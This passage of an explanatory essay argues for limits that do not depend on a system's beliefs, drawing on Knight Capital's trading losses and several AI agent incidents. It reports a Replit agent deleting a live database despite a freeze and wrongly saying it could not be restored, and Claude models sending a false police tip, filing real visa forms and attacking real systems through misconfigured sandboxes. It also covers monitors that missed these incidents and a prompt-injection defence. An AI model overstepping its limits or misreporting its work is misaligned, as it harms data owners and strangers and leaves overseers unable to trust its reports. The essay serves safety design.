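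Knight had a monitoring screen instead of a block, and the screen depended entirely on people watching it. According to the SEC, it gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

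Knight had one automatic cap, which kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The cap would probably have achieved little anyway, because each child order could be reasonable by itself and, as with insulin doses, a cap on each action does not limit the running total.

A cap on the total also has to count unfilled orders, which the position limits for some of Knight's trading groups left out. Suppose a firm has a limit of $100 million, holds $90 million of shares and has unfilled orders for another $30 million. If the software counts only completed trades, it will allow a further order for $10 million, and the firm may end up with $130 million. A delayed count has a similar effect. At Knight's average rate, a five-second delay would have allowed an extra $12 million.

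### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must block any order that would take a customer or the broker itself above a preset credit or capital threshold, and any order that appears to be a duplicate or to have an erroneous price or size.

To apply the threshold, the broker needs current prices and a running total of orders and trades, but not the program's reason for buying. The same block applies whether the program buys because of a good forecast or because of a missing counter. The rule also generally requires brokers to have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer's program cannot raise its own limit.

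The broker chooses the thresholds, and the rule requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed". Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

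A capital threshold limits the broker's own loss and protects other people only indirectly. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices. A modest threshold would also have prevented most of this harm, but in a thinly traded stock even a small position can move the price.

Blocking orders can also leave a firm in a dangerous state. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and is set to sell a matching fund so that price changes cancel out. If the cap blocks the sale, a 2% fall in the shares costs the firm $1 million. Designers can exempt orders that reduce the firm's exposure, much as they exempt braking from a limit on a robot's acceleration. The exemption depends on an accurate record of the firm's position, which Knight's monitoring tool did not provide when trading was heavy.

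In October 2011, ten months before its larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend disaster-recovery test. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still generating price quotes from the test data. Knight then changed that system so that it stopped quoting as soon as it had made a trade. This is a good limit because it works even if the prices are false again. But Knight applied it only to the system that had failed, and the SEC criticised the firm for not considering whether its other systems needed something similar.

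### The database that a Replit agent deleted

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or submitting a form, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. An agent can mistake a live system for a test system, which is more dangerous than the reverse because the agent may then act as if the consequences did not matter.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

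When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after its queries returned no data. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The agent also told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and the restore worked. The backup did not depend on the agent's understanding of the situation, but Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

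Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can do without requiring it to follow instructions more reliably.

### Whether Claude took real websites for test ones

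Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

The best-known case is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent to the police in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

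Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. It does not attribute this to Claude mistaking a real website for a test copy. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A model can do that even when it has correctly identified a website as real.

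Another set of cases looks more like a model confusing a test with reality. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model had closed it, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted incomplete visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts one application in May and 19 in August. The State Department had processed none of them. Neither account establishes whether the model mistook the live form for the practice one or simply looked for another way to finish.

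Anthropic has examined this question much more closely in four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

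The September assessment covers three of the incidents in depth, and the models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.
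- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

Only the research model seems to have simply misperceived its surroundings. Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 may not have been mistaken in any ordinary sense, since separate copies that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Better perception might therefore have prevented only one of these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A limit that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs also works when false beliefs are not the cause.

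After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. As a result, according to Bot Mutiny, the company has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

### An instruction and a credential

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test copy of its database, but somebody has entered the address of the live database by mistake. An instruction never to delete live data does not help, because it is an own-perception limit and the agent has mistaken the live data for a copy.

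The database server checks every command against the permissions of the credential the agent logged in with. If the credential does not allow deletion on the live server, the server rejects any delete command, whether the agent was confused, careless or acting on an instruction hidden in a customer's message.

An administrator still has to know which database is live, but can determine and check that in advance, whereas the agent has to judge it in the middle of a task. The administrator's decision can later become wrong, as can an engineer's decision about whether a robot arm could trap a hand. For example, someone may copy settings from the test server to the live one, or leave a more powerful credential in a file that the agent can read.

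The permissions also have to block every action that does the same damage as a forbidden one. An agent that may edit records but not delete them can overwrite every name and address with a blank, which is as bad for the customer as deletion. It is safer to let the agent add new versions of a record while the server keeps the old ones. However, the database then grows, and some privacy laws require companies to erase old data on request.

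### What the other caps rely on

A spending cap is the simplest limit, provided that the bank or payment company enforces it and the agent has no other way to pay. It relies on knowing the price at the moment of purchase, but the bill for rented computers may come later. If an agent starts servers that cost $50 an hour and the billing system is six hours behind, the agent can overshoot its cap by $300. A spending cap also doesn't limit actions that are free, including the false tip in Philadelphia.

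A cap on database changes should count rows rather than commands, because one command can empty a table with a million rows. The period matters too, since a cap of 50 changes an hour allows 1,200 a day. A limit of five submissions a month to any one website would have stopped 14 of the 19 visa applications in August, but not the police tip, which was a single submission.

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or overwriting data but still lets it do a lot of useful work, such as answering questions about sales. It assumes that reading has no side effects, but some web links confirm a subscription or cancel a booking as soon as a program opens them. When the data are private, reading them is itself a harm. In the incident with Opus 4.7, the model deleted records and also downloaded user data in bulk. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion but not the download.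 To limit leaks, a designer has to restrict where the agent can send information as well as what it can read.

An isolated copy, often called a sandbox, lets the agent act freely on data that nobody needs, but the protection depends on the isolation working. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software in recent evaluations. It did find sandboxes that people had misconfigured, and models had used those mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. Before a task starts, a conventional program can check for some of these errors by trying to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, and cancel the task if it succeeds, though it would miss any route it did not try.

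Isolation failed in another way with the visa applications, because the model had a practice form but could still reach the real one. If the network had blocked every address except the practice site, the broken page would have ended the task, and the only harm would have been a failed test. For the work to be useful, somebody must eventually apply the agent's changes from the copy to the live system, where the other caps are needed again.

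Delays and reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. Many systems keep deleted files in a bin for 30 days, and a payment service can hold a transfer overnight. These measures work whatever the agent believed, as the Replit backup did, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. A file deleted on the day of the tip would already have been gone from a 30-day bin. Some actions, such as leaking a password or medical record to a stranger, cannot be reversed at all. Others can be reversed only at a loss. Knight could close its positions, but by then they had cost it $460 million.

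Requiring a person's approval is the most flexible cap, but probably also the one that heavy use weakens most easily. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 100 minutes. Someone who has approved the first 150 without finding a problem is unlikely to read the rest as carefully. The doctors who approved nearly all of a program's insulin recommendations may have had the same difficulty staying careful.

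Approval also depends on what the approver sees. If the agent writes the request, its mistake will be in the request too. An agent that mistakes a real form for a practice one will ask to "submit practice form", which sounds harmless. The approver needs to see the actual address and data from a source that the agent does not write. Automatic monitors can have the same problem when they share the system's errors. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

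### Success and harm with the caps on

Anthropic's September assessment gives some idea of how much training can achieve without caps. The company simulated the faulty cybersecurity exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

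That is a large improvement, but a robot that hit people in 30% of tests would not be allowed near anyone. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the comparison is a little unfair. Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. The test also shows why a company would want both training and a sandbox. Training cut attempts by more than half, and a working sandbox would have kept all of them from reaching outsiders, including the older model's, which occurred in 80% of tests.

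Monitors that block actions did better than those that only read the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, and that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous actions in products such as its coding tool would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that tooling built after the October cases blocked all of them in tests. This is encouraging, but a filter designed around a set of incidents should be expected to catch them.

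Unlike these results, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measures how much useful work a cap prevents, for agents that handle email, banking and travel bookings. It studies a related misperception, in which an agent mistakes an attacker's text for an instruction from its user. In the paper's system, CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed policy, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

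The agent completed 77% of the tasks under CaMeL's security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Whether the protection is worth this drop depends on what a failure costs. If each uncompleted task costs the user $10, the protection costs an average of 70 cents per task, so it breaks even if it prevents one $700 accident in every thousand tasks. It probably isn't worth using for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it almost certainly is for one with access to a company's bank account.

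CaMeL's result does not carry over directly to an agent that confuses a live database with a copy. Its policies restrict where data may go and which actions the data may influence, so they could allow a deletion that the user requested but the agent runs on the wrong server. Replit's separation of databases addresses that mistake. It probably restricts a programmer little if everything can be tested on a copy, but it would restrict an agent much more if its job is to correct live records.

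### Choosing what to measure

Two measures, pressure and force, are enough to set limits for most blunt contacts with a robot. The events in this table have less in common with one another than those contacts do.

| Event | Size | Could anyone undo it? | A limit that ignores the system's beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 4 million trades, over $460 million lost | Only by trading at a loss | Automatic block at a position limit |
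| Knight Capital, 2011 | Nearly $7.5 million lost | Only by trading at a loss | Stop after one trade |
| Replit, 2025 | Records on about 2,400 people and companies | Yes, from a backup | No permission to delete live data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Records deleted, user data copied in bulk | Not the copying | No connection to the internet |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | One form | The police discarded it as spam | No ability to submit forms |
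| Visa applications, 2026 | 20 forms | None had been processed | Access to the practice site only |

Money is a good measure in the first two rows because every unwanted trade adds to the same total. The number of records is a worse one. Losing 2,400 business contacts is a nuisance if there is a backup from the night before, while losing one patient's allergy record could kill someone. For deletion, a better measure may be how much work would be lost if the company restored its latest backup. If backups run every hour and the agent cannot reach them, it can destroy at most an hour of work, however many records it deletes.

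Adding up leaks or false statements doesn't give a useful total, because the harm depends on who receives the information and what they do with it. Neither the agent nor its designer can measure that in advance. The Philadelphia tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it. If it had got through and happened to describe someone on the street that the page named, it could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

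Designers can instead cap the number of destinations. An agent that can send messages only to its user and ten approved websites may still say something false, but only to recipients someone has considered in advance. Such a list would have blocked the police form, but it would also have ruled out the test Anthropic was running, which needed the model to visit randomly chosen pages. For that test, Anthropic could have let the model open any page but submit nothing.
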